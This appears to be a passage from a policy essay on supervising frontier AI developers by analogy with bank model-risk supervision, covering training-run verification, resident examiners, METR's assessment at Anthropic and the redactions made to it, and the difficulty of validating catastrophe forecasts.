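- The verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's most valuable secrets. An isolated computer cluster that both sides trust would reduce the risk of leaks.
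- The largest model in the experiments had a billion parameters. The memorisation effect grew stronger with size, which is encouraging, but it weakened near the end of training.
- It checks only the run that the developer discloses, so finding a secret run would take a separate log of the company's computing.

Some later work has dealt with the problem that computers rarely repeat a large calculation exactly. In 2025, engineers at the company Thinking Machines Lab made a language model give identical answers to repeated requests, though it ran more slowly. Their work was about using models, but reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so their method could remove one obstacle to rerunning that stage. Cesarano and Monperrus still warned in their 2026 supply-chain study that a failed rerun of a large model's training proves nothing. Choi and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty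 by comparing short segments and tolerating small differences.

These methods aren't strong enough for a regulator to fine a developer on their results alone. But a law could already require developers to hash their training data, fix the random seed and keep checkpoints. These steps add little to the cost of training, and developers can't do them properly after the run. Verifiers could then use better tests developed by 2029 to check a model trained in 2027.

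### Independent challenge and resident examiners

Somebody also has to read the records and be able to act on them. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should supervise these companies roughly as they supervise banks. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings, and would have discretion over how to respond to what they found.

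Wills argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules and that developers know far more about it than governments do. Supervisors would learn from inside the companies and adjust their demands as they went. They might start by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. They could also learn of new capabilities before companies announced them.

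To give supervisors these powers, Wills would have the law ban certain activities, such as training a model above a computation threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Similarly, a bank in the EU that wants to use its own capital models has to accept inspections.

Wills concedes several drawbacks. Companies can pay much more than governments, so supervisors may become too friendly towards possible future employers. Discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full paper, suggests rotating supervisors between companies at least every five years and making them wait several years before they join a company they supervised. The waiting period could make it harder to hire experts from the industry.

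Supervisors who hold secrets also attract hackers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a supervisor with training records from every large developer would be a much more valuable target.

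Finance provides mixed evidence for Wills's proposal. The ECB's inspectors found more than 5,800 shortcomings in models that banks already had permission to use, so access does reveal faults. But British supervisors had repeatedly warned Citigroup before its flash crash, so even with legal powers they evidently found it easier to identify weaknesses than to get them fixed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

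Anthropic, which develops Claude, has tried a voluntary version of banking's resident examiners. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access, and wrote that this "has precedent in the banking industry". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team received company equipment and office space at Anthropic.

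The best test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

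METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores showed a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for not publishing information on computation and training, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative.

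Access did reveal how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI speedup was to a factor of two, an important detail that readers of the public version could hardly have discovered. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, putting the central estimate just below two and saying that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

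In May, METR (2026) had already written that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. This is similar to what banks call effective challenge, except that METR could not make Anthropic change anything.

A bank can't cancel part of its supervisor's examination, but Bot Mutiny reports that during the autumn assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

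SE Gyges (2026) predicted some of these problems in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges objects that METR has only about 35 employees, that some have close social ties to AI companies, that it accepts free use of their models, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, although METR disclosed this and had a colleague review the person's work. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, while in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest American banking groups.

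METR's published disagreements are evidence that the arrangement has some value. But the objection about authority is right, and hiring more staff would not fix the problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. For the later assessment, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. That right is worth putting into law because it at least lets readers know how much they have to take on trust. The law could also require that a public authority receive the full version.

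### Catastrophes are too rare to count

A bank eventually learns whether its credit model works, because it can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The car lender could see within a year that something was wrong when 520 borrowers defaulted instead of the predicted 400. A frontier AI developer can't check its forecasts of catastrophe this way, because it would have to wait for several catastrophes to happen.

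Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a typical frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Ten such models operate for a year and nothing happens. Assuming that the risks are independent, the chance of this result is:

- 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% if the risk is 1 in 1,000
- 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% if the risk is 1 in 50

The clean record is therefore weak evidence for the lower risk estimate, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 20. Validators have to rely more on laboratory tests, near misses and the developer's reasoning. This makes independent challenge more important than in banking, because later outcomes won't expose a bad argument. It is also harder, because two competent experts can disagree for years without a result that settles the question.

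Frontier models are also trained on far more data than lenders' models. A validator can inspect the car lender's 218,000 loans for missing values and odd exclusions. Nobody can read 20 trillion tokens, so reviewers need samples, automatic searches and an account of the filters that staff applied. It may also be impossible to trace an answer to a particular document. A full training record would help establish what the developer did and knew, but might not explain why the model behaved as it did.

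Bank supervisors also have a range of penalties. They can raise a bank's capital requirement slightly for a small fault, and the extra capital absorbs losses if the model is wrong. A similar reserve held by an AI developer would not undo a catastrophe. AI regulators mostly have fines, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of the revenue at which its heavier duties begin. Lawmakers who wanted graduated penalties could let the regulator limit how many people use a model, or how much computation goes into the next one, until the developer filled the gap in its records.

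### Habits not worth copying

European trading rules require firms to record material changes without defining "material", so each firm can choose a definition that suits it. Vague wording can be reasonable in a new field, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles under close oversight and move towards specific rules as regulators learn more. That works only if someone oversees developers closely. Without supervisors, a law should contain at least one trigger that the developer can't redefine.

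The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance is another poor model, because it comes close to imposing a duty without consequences. But regulators can revise guidance faster than lawmakers can revise a law when the technology changes. Lawmakers could keep that flexibility by putting the duty and the penalty in a law and the format of the records in guidance. The penalty for a missing record has to be large, or a developer might find it cheaper to lose a damaging log than to let an investigator read it.

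AI regulators should also avoid the kind of compulsory handover that trading firms resisted in Regulation AT. But a court challenge to a subpoena could take months, so regulators need a quicker way to examine a model after an incident. Inspecting the model at the developer's offices, as Giancarlo suggested for source code, would meet much of that need. METR's staff worked roughly this way at Anthropic, which suggests that a determined examiner can learn a good deal without taking the model away.

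Financial firms also write many documents mainly to show examiners, and these can be out of date for years without causing trouble inside the firm. Engineers notice much sooner if a log they use to restart failed runs is wrong. Regulators need a common form so that they can compare developers, but software could fill in most of it from such logs. Staff would then write only the parts that need judgement, such as why they rejected a safer version.

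### When a bank rents a frontier model

Banking rules and AI rules overlap when a bank uses a frontier model. Suppose the car lender rents one to answer borrowers' questions about late payments. Even if the Federal Reserve's guidance covered generative AI, the lender could not document training it had never seen. Harker wants examiners to use existing tools, but they can't use those tools to make a bank produce records that only the developer has.

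Besides a fixed version and notice of changes, the most useful things the lender could ask for in its contract would be access to test results and a promise to store old versions for as long as customers can sue. A large bank might get some of these terms, but a small car lender would probably have to accept the standard ones. A developer may refuse to keep an old version running because it takes up expensive computers. Storing the old version is a more realistic request because it is much cheaper.

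Better documents from the developer would help every customer at once. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay on British policy, argues that governments can ask the frontier companies once or ask intermediaries thousands of times. If 3,000 banks each sent the developer 200 questions, its staff would have to write 600,000 answers, most of them repeated. One technical file, checked by an independent examiner, could replace most of that work. But a general file can't show that the model explains a particular bank's late fees correctly, and a mistake in it would mislead all 3,000 banks.

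The lender can test its own use without anyone's permission. Suppose it puts the same 500 questions to the chatbot every night and normally finds about ten wrong answers. If an unannounced update doubled the error rate, it would expect about 20. With independent errors, the normal night-to-night standard deviation is only about three, so staff would probably notice. But if the model gives disastrous advice once in 10,000 answers, a night's test has only about a 5% chance of catching it:

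1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The lender can run its own tests on the chatbot, so it should start there and keep its questions, the answers and the model's stated version. It should also limit what the chatbot can do, for example by preventing it from changing a repayment plan without a member of staff. Neither measure would show whether the developer trained the model on unsuitable data or ignored a warning during training. To find that out, the lender depends on somebody with access to the developer's records, and no bank supervisor currently gives lenders routine assurance about the training.
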